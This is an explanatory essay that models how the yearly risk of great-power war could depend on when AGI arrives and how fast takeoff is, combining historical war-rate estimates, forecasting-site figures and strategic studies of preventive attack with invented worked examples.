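# Great-power war risk as a function of when AGI arrives and how fast takeoff is

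## The terms and the background rate of great-power war

Great-power war is direct armed conflict between two or more of the world's most powerful states. The two world wars are the obvious modern cases, and nothing on their scale has happened since 1945. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. AGI could shift economic and military power quickly from one state to another, and a state that expects to lose power may prefer to fight before the shift happens. The size of that danger depends partly on whether AGI comes in 2028, 2035 or 2050, and on whether AI then takes months or years to go from roughly human level to far beyond it.

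One way to estimate the risk is to model how the yearly chance of war changes over time, depending on when AGI arrives and how fast it then improves, and average the result over many possible dates and speeds. Published work covers each part of such a model, but no published model combines them. A worked example therefore has to use invented inputs, so it illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

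The model uses six terms, which are defined here with invented numbers. The hazard rate is the chance per year that war starts, given that it has not started yet. The cumulative probability is the chance that war has started by some date. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, it reaches about 10% after ten years. A conditional probability is the chance of war if something else is true, such as 15% by 2040 if AGI arrives by 2030. The arrival date is the date on which AGI first exists. Nobody knows it, so forecasters assign probabilities to different dates, with perhaps a 50% chance by 2035. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it; six months would be fast and ten years slow. The background rate is the hazard rate outside the period around AGI's arrival, when the danger may be higher or lower than usual. It might be 1% a year, and it is the first thing to estimate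 because everything else in the model raises or lowers it.

### From a yearly rate to a probability

If the hazard rate stays the same from year to year, one formula turns it into a cumulative probability:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Avoiding war until a given date means avoiding it in every year until then, and at 2% a year the chance of that is 0.98 raised to the number of years. The exponential does the same multiplication over intervals much shorter than a year. Subtracting the chance of unbroken peace from 1 gives the chance of at least one war. When the rate changes over time, the sum of the yearly rates replaces "rate × years". For example, ten years at 1% followed by two years at 5% add up to 0.20, which gives an 18% chance of war.

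A constant rate also means that the chance of a new war doesn't depend on how long peace has lasted. Lewis Fry Richardson proposed this model in the 1940s, and Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested it on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 soldiers each. A new war started every 1.91 years on average. Clauset could not distinguish the gaps between wars from those of a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a constant average rate. Most of those wars were small, though, and many involved no great power, so the result supports the constant-rate formula more than it supports any particular rate to use in it.

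For great powers, the usual starting number comes from a longer stretch of history. Stephen Clare's *Great power conflict*, a problem profile published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the rate at about two major wars between great powers a century over the past 500 years, or 2% a year. At that rate, the expected number of wars over 80 years is 1.6, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−1.6), or 80%, which is Clare's figure for the rest of the century. Other historians' lists average 1.5 such wars a century. Clare thinks the difference between the two rates hardly matters, and the lower one reduces the 80% to 70%.

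A rate that fits five centuries may be too high for the present one. Clare therefore allows for the possibility that major wars have become less likely, and estimates a 45% chance of one in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. Under the formula, this corresponds to a constant annual rate of −ln(0.55) ÷ 77, or about 0.8%, which gives a 19% chance over the 27 years to 2050. Clare gives 22% for the same period, also on the assumption that the probability is constant over time.

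The gap is small, and it probably arises because Clare divides belief between two views: that war is as likely as ever, and that it has become rarer. Suppose, for example, that someone puts a 35% weight on a rate of 2% a year and a 65% weight on a rate of 0.4%. The combined probability is 45% over 77 years, which matches Clare's figure, and 21% over 27 years or 22% over 28. So the printed 22% looks like the result of mixing two constant rates rather than using a single one in the middle. In any model that averages over uncertain rates, the early years carry more risk than the later ones. If there has been no war by 2060, the lower rate is more likely to be the true one, and the estimate for the years after 2060 should fall.

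Clare's overall estimate is about a one-in-three chance (30%, in the more exact version) that, before 2050, there will be a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. But the figure of two a century counts only "general wars", which Clare, following the political scientist Jack Levy, defines as wars involving at least two-thirds of the great powers and more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. A border war between China and India could meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

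Clare also reaches one in three after weighing present tensions, other people's forecasts and the prospect that competition over AI makes war more likely. A model that uses this figure as the background rate and then adds extra risk around AGI therefore counts some of the same risk twice. The historical rate avoids this problem, whatever its other faults, because it doesn't include any risk from AI.

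### Whether the rate fell after 1945

The choice between 2% and a lower figure depends on an argument about the decades since the Second World War, which the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the "long peace". The psychologist Steven Pinker made the optimistic case famous in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). On this view, the peace has causes that are still at work. Nuclear weapons make war between their owners ruinous, trade gives states more to lose by fighting, and international institutions give them somewhere to bargain. About half of all countries are now democracies, by Clare's count, against fewer than one in ten in 1945. For great powers, deterrence is the most convincing of these causes, since it began when the peace did and directly affects those states. Democracy explains much less, because the Soviet Union was not a democracy and China isn't either.

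Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thought the peace between great powers might be luck. *An End to War?*, a summary of his project from the Mershon Center, the university's centre for international security, starts from the same two wars a century. At 2% a year, the chance of going 80 years without such a war is exp(−1.6), or 20%. Braumoeller estimated that it would take 150 years without one to establish a trend, which means waiting until nearly the end of this century. That figure follows from the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, since the chance of going 150 years without a war is 0.98^150, or just under 5%.

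By the same test, eighty years without a great-power war rule out only constant rates above about 3.7% a year at the 5% level. The peace alone is therefore compatible with any background rate from close to zero to nearly twice the historical average.

The peace does shift the odds between particular views. In the earlier illustration, eighty peaceful years have a 73% chance at a rate of 0.4% a year and a 20% chance at 2%, so the peace is about 3.6 times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who started at even odds should now put 78% on the lower rate. Someone who started with 65% on the old, higher rate should now put about 34% on it. Neither would be justified in dismissing the higher rate. Clare doubts that anyone can reasonably put less than about 15% on the view that war is as likely as it ever was.

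The count of wars leaves out near misses. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and both sides sent up fighters, the American ones carrying nuclear weapons. The U-2 pilot corrected course in time. Episodes like this make it harder to believe that the rate of great-power war during the Cold War was negligible, but they could equally show that leaders who fear nuclear war take care to de-escalate.

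Braumoeller also looked at how often states use force against each other, including in clashes smaller than wars, on the theory that this measures their willingness to risk war. The raw count rose after the First World War, but so did the number of states, and many pairs of states (Bolivia and Botswana, in his example) have no occasion to fight. When he counted only the pairs that plausibly might fight, he found essentially no change in 200 years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Braumoeller said that he had wanted Pinker to be right, had tested three meanings of "decline of war", and had found a decline in only one, at the end of the Cold War.

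Relying on this for great-power war has two problems. First, the standard data source, the Correlates of War project, begins just after the Napoleonic Wars, in an unusually quiet stretch of European history, and its early rules for what counts as a state leave out much of the rest of the world. Braumoeller accepted the complaint about missing states but replied that statistical tests are designed to allow for quiet stretches. That addresses the worry about chance, but the early records still omit some of the fighting. Second, skirmishes may be a bad proxy for great-power war. If nuclear weapons work mainly by stopping clashes from growing, the number of clashes could stay flat while the chance of a great-power war fell a long way.

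Clauset counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which takes in the top quarter of his 95 wars. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. This apparent halving of the rate is consistent with chance. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of large wars never changed, keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the real list. In 62% of the simulations, there was a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the postwar one. Long gaps between large wars are normal because a very few wars account for most of the deaths. He calculated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for another 100 years before anyone could distinguish it from chance.

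Clauset acknowledges that there are few large wars to study, which gives any test little statistical power. The Dupuy Institute's *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023) argues that the true rate of very large wars could have dropped substantially after 1950 and the usual tests would still be unlikely to detect it. Failing to find a change is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Clauset also suggests that the steady worldwide rate he found could hide a real peace among the mainly European powers and more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, the worldwide rate is a poor guide to how often great powers fight each other.

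Researchers who study war deaths rather than the number of wars tend to find a break in the pattern. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) gives 1950 as its best estimate of when the pattern of battle deaths changed, with 1939 and 1965 also likely candidates. *Pi-Change* (2026) finds breaks at the two world wars and interprets them as support for the long peace, but its method starts from 1914 and 1939 as expected break points, so the finding is less independent than it looks. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) also notes that some studies find a downward trend and others find none. These positions are partly compatible. As the *Hemoclysm Working Paper* explains, the sceptics accept that battle deaths have fallen since 1945 but deny that this proves a change in the underlying odds, since a run of luck would look the same. A model of when war starts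 needs the odds of an outbreak, which death tolls measure only indirectly.

A modeller can therefore defend any background rate for general wars from well under 1% to about 2% a year. Clare's 0.8% is a sensible starting point, mostly because it doesn't favour either end of that range.

### What counts as a great-power war

The dispute over whether great-power war became rarer after 1945 is partly about which wars to count. Braumoeller's baseline of two general wars a century gives a 24% chance of 70 years without one. Pinker counted all wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945, and put the chance of a 65-year stretch with only one such war (Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought) at about one in a thousand. Wars in this wider class used to be much more common, so their near-absence since 1945 is much more surprising. It is quite possible that both calculations are right, and that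 limited wars between great powers have become rarer while the odds of a general war remain unknown.

Definitions can also make a forecast wrong, as happened on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' predictions. Barnett (2020), in *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, asked users to predict the date. In March 2023 the median answer was 2048. About a year later the question closed with the answer 21 April 2024, although no new war between major powers had broken out.

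The rules explain this, because they counted a war between any two of the world's ten largest military spenders. Two countries were "at war" if one declared it, if territory was occupied with at least 250 casualties, or if news media described them that way. Russia was in the top ten and had been waging full-scale war on Ukraine since February 2022. Ukraine was outside the top ten until late April 2024, when the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which publishes the standard ranking of military budgets, released its figures for 2023 and placed Ukraine eighth. The war therefore almost certainly came to count as the "next great-power war" because of Ukraine's new spending rank, about two years after the fighting began.

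A successor question defines great powers by GDP, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In November 2025 its median forecast was April 2045, and the middle half of the forecast ran from July 2035 to December 2069. Only 19 people had contributed. In December 2024 the median had been March 2042, according to the listing beside a related question by ForkLeaf, *Will the next "Great Power" war be a nuclear war?* A median about 19 years away corresponds to a constant rate of 3.6% a year, well above any of Clare's estimates.

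Stricter definitions give lower probabilities. Metaculus' forecast for *world war three before 2050* was 22% in September 2026. The question requires more than 10 million deaths and the involvement of countries with over 30% of world GDP or over half of the world's people. Naming the combatants also narrows the definition. The forecast for *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens 2021) was 10% in October 2025, half its June 2023 level. Applying the formula to these figures gives the following results.

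| Source | What counts | Figure | Constant yearly rate it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, historical | General war among most of the great powers | Two a century | 2.0% |
| 80,000 Hours, adjusted | Major great-power war | 45% over 77 years | 0.8% |
| 80,000 Hours, overall judgement | 1,000 battle deaths in a year; US, China, Russia or India on each side | 30% before 2050 | 1.3% |
| Successor to Barnett's question | War between powers chosen by GDP, population or Security Council seat | Median April 2045 | 3.6% |
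| Metaculus, world war | More than 10 million deaths, plus the size test | 22% before 2050 | 1.1% |
| Stevens | US-Russia war with 1,000 battle deaths | 10% before 2050 | 0.4% |
| Clauset | Any war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War | 43% in a century | 0.6% |

The forecasts do not fit together well. Clare's 1.3% is for a war with 1,000 battle deaths, and the Metaculus crowd's 1.1% is for one with 10 million deaths of all kinds. Both could be right only if most great-power wars turned into world wars, and Clare considers a world war much less likely than 30%. Clare's figure also looks low beside the forecasts for single pairs of countries in the same profile. In June 2023 these were 17% for a US-China war before 2035, 19% for China and India before 2035, and 20% for the United States and Russia before 2050. If the three risks were independent, the chance of at least one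 war would be 46%. They are not, and a shared cause would lower the total towards 20%, so Clare's 30% is possible, but it assumes a good deal of overlap.

Another drawback of using these forecasts as inputs is that the forecasters know about AI, so their numbers presumably already include some of the effects they expect from it, as Clare's one in three does.

The choice of background rate matters more the later AGI arrives. If AGI arrives at the start of 2028, the chance of a great-power war between the start of 2027 and its arrival is 0.4% at the low rate of 0.4% a year and 2% at the historical rate. For an arrival in 2035 the chance is 3% or 15%, and for 2050 it is 9% or 37%, from the background rate alone. With AGI only a year away, resolving the dispute over the long peace would barely change the result, and almost all the risk of war in the model would have to come from what AGI itself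 sets off.

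## A short period of raised war risk around AGI

The transition window is the period around AGI's arrival in which the hazard rate differs from the background rate. It can begin before AGI exists, because a state may react to what it expects a rival to build, and it can last for some time after AGI arrives.

The simplest way to put this into the model is to use three constant rates. The background rate applies until the window opens, a window rate applies while it is open, and an aftermath rate applies from then on. If the window opens in T years and lasts L years, and the forecast covers H years in all, the chance of war is:

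P = 1 − exp(−[background × T + window × L + aftermath × (H − T − L)])

The part in square brackets is the sum of the yearly rates. The danger would more realistically rise and fall gradually than suddenly, but a smoother curve would give much the same answer because only the sum matters. Three years at 5% add 0.15 to the sum, and so do successive years at 3%, 9% and 3%.

The closest published models are about the race to build AGI. In one from the American research organisation RAND, outcomes depend on whether a state chooses to speed up AGI development, weighing the benefits of being first against the risks it sees. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses the race as a series of games and works out what each player would probably do. It then adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, which could give rivals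 a reason to cooperate. Models like these help explain why a state would race, but a modeller would still have to supply the yearly chance of war.

### An invented example

The example below covers the 24 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050. The background rate is 0.8% a year, derived earlier from Clare's estimate. The other inputs, a three-year window at 5% a year followed by an aftermath at 0.4% a year, are invented for illustration.

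| Window opens | War starts before the window | War starts during it | War starts after it | Total by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 2.4% | 13.6% | 5.8% | 21.8% |
| In 10 years | 7.7% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 24.0% |
| In 20 years | 14.8% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| Never | – | – | – | 17.5% |

(Because of rounding, the parts do not always add up exactly.)

The window is equally dangerous whenever it opens, but later AGI gives a higher total risk because the example assumes that AGI leaves the world safer than before. Each year of delay replaces a year at 0.4% with one at 0.8%. A window that opens in three years leaves 18 years at the lower rate before the end of 2050, while one that opens in 20 years leaves only one such year. The chance of a war during the window falls slightly with delay, but only because a war is more likely to have broken out already.

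The end date also matters, because with the same rates AGI makes war more likely by 2050 but less likely by 2100. Compared with three ordinary years, the window adds 0.126 to the sum, and each year of the aftermath subtracts 0.004. Offsetting the window therefore takes more than 31 years of aftermath, and the example has at most 18 by 2050. By the end of 2100, the chance of war is 44.7% without AGI, 40.2% if the window opens in 20 years and 36.0% if it opens in three.

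A fixed end date can also make late AGI look safer than it is. If the window opens in 22 years, its last year is 2051, after the forecast ends. The total drops to 24.1% only because the forecast leaves out that year's risk.

### Risks that grow with time and risks that come once

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the distinction helps in choosing how to model the window. A state risk grows with the time spent exposed to it. The chance of an asteroid strike, for example, is roughly twice as high over two centuries as over one. Bostrom also counts the danger of a great war in a world of states with no authority above them as a state risk. A transition risk (some writers call it a step risk) comes with a change from one condition to another and ends when the change is complete. Running across a minefield twice as fast,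 for example, does not halve the danger, because the number of steps stays about the same.

The background and aftermath rates describe state risks, but the risk in the window could be of either kind. If the danger comes from years of crises and suspicion, it makes sense to multiply a rate by the window's length, as the example does. If it comes from a single decision, such as whether to strike before a rival finishes its project, the model should add one fixed amount of risk, however long the window lasts. A fixed amount of 0.15 leaves every figure in the total column unchanged, so the choice matters only when takeoff speed changes the window's length.

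Delaying AGI adds state risk from the background, but it may reduce the transition risk if states use the time to prepare, and it could also increase it. In the essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that a lasting slowdown in AI progress would help, while a temporary pause might make the period after it more explosive, especially if some states kept working in secret. In the example, a pause that raised the window's contribution from 0.15 to 0.25 would add as much risk as 12.5 extra years at the background rate. Cotton-Barratt still thinks a well-timed pause could help if leaders used it to reach a shared understanding of their situation.

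### How high the window rate might be

Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to rise during takeoff for two reasons. One is what he calls fundamental instability, where there is no peaceful arrangement that every side has an interest in keeping. The other is failure to navigate, where a workable arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it.

His argument builds on a classic paper by the political scientist James Fearon on why rational states fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they fight anyway is the commitment problem. A state about to build a superweapon could promise never to use it, and its rival might concede a lot in return, but nothing would force the state to keep its word once it had the weapon. The threat of retaliation now helps keep states to their promises. A state that got far enough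 ahead in AI might no longer have to fear retaliation, and a rival that saw this coming might decide to fight while it still could.

Private information is another of Fearon's explanations for war. Faster research would leave each state with more secrets about its own strength, so each side might overrate its chances of winning. A state with a hidden advantage could try to demonstrate it on a small scale, but this would give the other side a chance to learn and respond. Cotton-Barratt gives less weight to disputes over things that can't be divided, though he can imagine a new one, in which one state wants no powerful AI anywhere and another insists on building it.

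Leaders could also fail to navigate this period without any such logic. Under stress, they might misread a situation with no precedent, or hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair. A dictator who hopes AI will make it possible to rule without anyone's support might accept a war that is terrible for the country. National pride could lead states to reject agreements that require them to give up some sovereignty.

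These mechanisms are plausible, but they don't give a rate, and Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in any absolute estimate. As a rough guide, he suggests that someone who knew only that AI would upset the present balance might think a tenfold fall in the risk of all-out war as likely as a tenfold rise. If the background rate is 0.8% a year, the new rate is then equally likely to be 0.08% or 8%, which average 4%. Complete uncertainty about the direction therefore gives a rate five times the background rate, and not far from the 5% in the example. This result depends heavily on the factor of ten, since a threefold fall or rise gives an average of only 1.3%.

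A study of one particular route to war is less alarming. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AGI could tempt a state to use force to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. RAND published the study under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Its framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of the founders of Anthropic, quotes in full. In plainer words, they are:

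- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well an attack, or some other preventive measure, would work
- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

The pressure to attack is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that whoever gets there first will keep both. Even then, a strike makes little sense if the rival can rebuild its project within months, and attacking a nuclear power could lead to enormous losses. Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive action and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They judged that a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

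One way to read "low" is a window rate of 1.5% a year, about twice the background rate. In the example, that gives a 13.2% chance of war by the end of 2050 if the window opens in three years and 18.9% if it opens in 20, compared with 17.5% without AGI. Early AGI would then reduce the risk of war, because the calm period after the window would outweigh the fairly small rise in risk during it. But the window rate also has to cover wars that begin through confusion or a leader's private ambition, in addition to preventive wars.

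Another way to check the 5% is to break a route to war into steps. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* does this for the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter each other from a dash for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The theory depends on three claims:

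1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will act to disable the American project.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

On this theory, the danger of war comes from cases where the first two claims are true and the last is false. If each of the three claims has even odds, and the resulting confrontation has even odds of becoming a great-power war, the chance of war is about 6% over three years, or about 2% a year. For this route alone to justify the example's rate of 5% a year, which gives a 14% chance of war during the window if peace holds until it opens, each of the four steps would need a probability of about 61%. These odds are invented too.

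### Where in the window the danger peaks

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) gives the window more structure. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, and the report's author is Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes does not estimate when AGI will come. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and asks what choices the United States and China would face in four phases:

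- Neither country has AGI yet, and each is trying to build it.
- One of the two is on the cusp of success.
- One has AGI and the other doesn't.
- Both have it.

A state might attack to prevent a rival's AGI monopoly when the rival is close to building AGI, or to preserve its own monopoly while it is the only state with AGI. If Burdette and Demelash are right that the second kind of attack is more likely, the hazard rate for war should peak after AGI arrives, not just before.

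Their four variables may explain this. A state that was losing the race would have to attack, and risk a war, before anyone knew whether its rival's project would succeed. A state that already had AGI would be less uncertain about what its rival stood to gain, and AGI might have given it better weapons or cyber tools, which would let it attack with fewer losses. But the leader could also try to stay ahead without fighting by improving its own AI faster, while the state that is behind may see no such alternative.

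The length of each phase matters as much as its rate. One year on the cusp at 3% followed by two years of monopoly at 6% a year sums to 0.15, the same as the original window. If the other state catches up after one year of monopoly, the sum falls to 0.09, and the chance of war during the window falls from 14% to 9%. A close race would leave less time for a war to preserve a monopoly, though it may feel more dangerous while it lasts.

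Much of the public reaction to CNAS's report was about an attack by the state that is behind. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's suggestion that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But he calls military strikes on data centres the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He still wants the American government to plan for such strikes, and the report recommends that officials rehearse the decision in a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project.

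The model has to treat attacks and wars as separate events. Suppose there were a 20% chance each year of serious sabotage, and one case in ten led to a great-power war. Sabotage would then add 2 percentage points to the annual hazard rate for war, but most of the attacks would never appear in a count of wars.

Other writers doubt that the period when AGI has a single owner is the main danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, includes competing views on whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous years before AGI or from the speed and competitiveness of the race itself. CNAS also warns that the phases it describes could blur together if AGI does not arrive at a single moment visible to outsiders. A government might then believe that its rival was about to reach AGI when the rival was years away or already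 had it. This blurring would remove the clear deadline that makes a preventive attack tempting, but it would make attacks based on a mistake more likely. A modeller who accounts for it should probably use a longer window of raised risk, with a lower rate of war within it.

### What opens and closes the window

Leaders act on what they expect, so the period of raised risk could begin when their expectations change, years before anyone has AGI. In an extreme case described by Cotton-Barratt, a technology that would let a state destroy its rivals' nuclear forces in a single strike could give states a reason to go to war before anyone had finished building it.

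Governments also differ in how strongly they believe in AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. China's leaders may therefore be slower than America's to see a rival's progress as an emergency. This only partly reduces the risk, because one frightened government is enough to start the period of raised war risk.

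This creates a dilemma for government advisers. Clark points out that, given the RAND findings, persuading leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful could make them more willing to attack. Cotton-Barratt nevertheless recommends spreading good analysis of the strategic situation, because leaders who don't understand it may stumble into war, and he thinks deliberately keeping them uninformed is a fragile strategy. Which effect is larger depends partly on how decisive AGI would actually be. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes fail. If that is correct, better information should calm leaders, but it could alarm them if AGI really would be decisive.

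Several developments could end the period of raised risk. Most obviously, the other state could get AGI too, which would end the monopoly and the motive to preserve it. Clark explains that slow diffusion would also help, because a state that expects to have time to catch up has less reason to fight. A credible agreement to share power over AI would help too. Cotton-Barratt stresses sharing power as well as benefits, since many people and institutions would not be satisfied with money alone. He also hopes that AI could help, for instance by inspecting weapons programmes without revealing other secrets, or by negotiating deals that people would miss. But he expects the danger to come before such tools are good enough or trusted. Developing them sooner would bring the period to an earlier end.

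Making AI projects harder to destroy is another option. In a passage that Clark quotes, the RAND study recommends spreading AGI development across "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that an attack on a few sites could not stop it. RAND has also published a broader strategy called AGI Rideout, modelled on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It combines a more resilient AI industry with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down.

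Resilience conflicts with mutual assured AI malfunction, though, because deterrence by sabotage works only if each side's data centres remain vulnerable. Once the leader has dispersed and hardened its data centres, a small attack will no longer stop its project, and the other state has to choose between a much larger attack and none. Resilience would therefore reduce the number of attacks but might make the remaining ones more likely to turn into wars. The period when the leader is still dispersing and hardening its data centres is also dangerous, because the state that is behind can see that its chance to strike is disappearing.

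### When the aftermath is dangerous

The example assumed that after this period the risk of war would fall to 0.4% a year, half the background rate. It might fall because AI makes agreements easier to verify, or because both sides settle into a new form of deterrence. One state might also become too strong for any other to fight, which would keep the peace in a way that many people would hate.

A worse aftermath is just as easy to imagine. Two states with AGI would still be rivals, and each could keep developing new weapons so quickly that the other struggled to keep up. The danger could last for decades if attack became much easier than defence, or if nuclear forces could no longer survive a first strike. CNAS treats the period when both states have AGI as another phase of competition, with its own choices and risks.

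Changing only the aftermath rate in the example gives these chances of war by the end of 2050:

| Window opens | Aftermath at 0.4% a year | Aftermath at 0.8% | Aftermath at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 21.8% | 27.2% | 35.9% |
| In 10 years | 24.0% | 27.2% | 32.6% |
| In 20 years | 26.9% | 27.2% | 27.7% |

If the aftermath rate is 1.5%, the order reverses and early AGI becomes the most dangerous case, because the world then spends 18 years at a higher risk than before the window. If the aftermath rate equals the background rate, the date of AGI makes no difference, as long as the whole window falls before the end of 2050.

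Someone who gave even odds to 0.4% and 1.5% would get 28.8%, 28.3% and 27.3% for windows opening in three, 10 and 20 years. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. The model therefore gives someone without a firm view about life after AGI almost no reason to prefer an early or a late arrival. It would give them a reason only if the window were more dangerous at some dates than others, for example because states had used the extra years to prepare.

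## How takeoff speed changes the length and intensity of the risk

A faster takeoff shortens the transition, leaving fewer years in which a war could start. It may also make each of those years more dangerous, because power shifts faster between states and leaders have less time to respond. Whether a fast takeoff is safer than a slow one depends on which effect is larger.

In the earlier example, the window lasted three years and had a hazard rate of 5% a year. To let the rate vary with speed, suppose that for a window of w years it is:

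rate = 5% × (w ÷ 3)^(−a)

The exponent a measures how strongly speed raises the yearly danger. Halving the window leaves the rate unchanged if a is 0, doubles it if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. Multiplying the rate by the length of the window gives the sum of the yearly rates:

sum = 0.15 × (w ÷ 3)^(1 − a)

The table gives the chance of war during the window if peace holds until it opens. As before, the inputs are invented.

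| Length of window | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.5% | 5.9% | 13.9% | 59.3% |
| One year | 4.9% | 8.3% | 13.9% | 36.2% |
| Three years | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Ten years | 39.3% | 24.0% | 13.9% | 4.4% |

Cutting the window from three years to one lowers the risk from 14% to 5%, leaves it at 14%, or raises it to 36%, depending entirely on the value of a. The other two years become part of the aftermath, where a risk of 0.4% a year adds less than one percentage point.

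Bostrom's two kinds of risk are special cases of this formula. A state risk has a = 0, and a transition risk of fixed size has a = 1. The value of a is above 1 only if the transition itself becomes more dangerous when it happens quickly, as crossing a minefield does when the runner has no time to look for mines.

The formula is unreliable for long windows. With an a of 2, it gives a ten-year window a rate of 0.45% a year, below the background rate of 0.8%. Applying the exponent only to the risk above the background rate would fix this, and it would change the results for windows of one to three years by less than five percentage points.

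### Why a rapid shift in power could cause war

The best reason to expect a high value of *a* is the commitment problem, one of the explanations for war that Cotton-Barratt takes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed why the speed of the change matters.

Powell considers two states that divide a stream of benefits. One is strong now but declining, and could fight to lock in a large share. The other is rising, and can try to prevent war by promising the declining state a generous share. But once the rising state is stronger, it may want to break that promise, and it certainly will want to if the shift in power is large and rapid enough. The declining state therefore fights while it still has the advantage.

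The condition for war is:

δR₂ − R₁ > B − (D₁ + R₁)

B is the total value of all present and future benefits. D₁ and R₁ are what the declining and rising states would expect to get by fighting now, and R₂ is what the rising state would expect to get by fighting in the next round of bargaining. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next round. The states fight if what the rising state gains by waiting (the left side) is larger than what a war now would destroy (the right side).

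In peace, the declining state can at best take everything in this round and whatever is left in the next after the rising state gets R₂. This has a present value of B − δR₂. If D₁ is larger, no offer is good enough. Subtracting R₁ from both sides of D₁ > B − δR₂ and rearranging gives the condition above.

For example, suppose the benefits are worth 1 each year and δ is 0.9, so B is 10. Each state has an even chance of winning a war now. The war would destroy 20% of the total and the winner would take the rest, so each state expects 4 from fighting. AGI then raises the rising state's chance of winning to 90% and its expected value from fighting to 7.2.

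If this shift happens within a year, the rising state gains 0.9 × 7.2 − 4 = 2.48 by waiting, while a war now would destroy 2. The declining state can get at most 3.52 from peace, less than the 4 it expects from war, so it fights. If the same shift is spread evenly over two years, the declining state can get up to 4.17 from peace, and a deal is possible. The deal would be hard to accept, because the rising state would have to hand over almost all the benefits for two years.

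The extra year helps because the rising state can make payments while its rival is still strong enough to insist on them. It would not help if nothing changed for two years and the whole shift then came at once, because the declining state could fight at the last moment. So in this model a gradual takeoff makes peace easier, while delaying takeoff has no effect by itself.

Powell's condition gives a yes or no answer, but it can still suggest a value for a if it is uncertain how much a war would destroy. Suppose a war is equally likely to destroy any share of the total from nothing to half. With the other numbers unchanged, the declining state would fight in 27% of cases if the shift took three years and in 47% if it took one. The summed yearly rates double, from 0.31 to 0.64, which corresponds to an a of about 1.65. Shortening the shift from one year to six months raises the share only to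 52%, for an a of about 1.2. The exponent falls towards 1 because most states that would fight over a six-month shift would already fight over a one-year shift. The percentages are far too high to use as forecasts, since they depend on the assumption that AGI moves the odds from 50% to 90%.

Wars can also start for reasons unrelated to commitment problems. Suppose that half of the original 0.15 comes from preventive war with an a of 1.65, and the other half from misunderstandings that occur at a constant yearly rate. Cutting the window from three years to one then raises the risk only from 14% to 16%. The overall a would be well above 1 only if preventive motives accounted for most of the danger.

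Commitment problems might account for more of the war risk than attacks on AI projects alone would suggest. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* finds that they also arise in conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. Taiwan's chip factories are an obvious modern candidate, because controlling them would help a state get ahead in AI. The faster AI improves, the more valuable that control would be.

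### Whether a long approach is more dangerous

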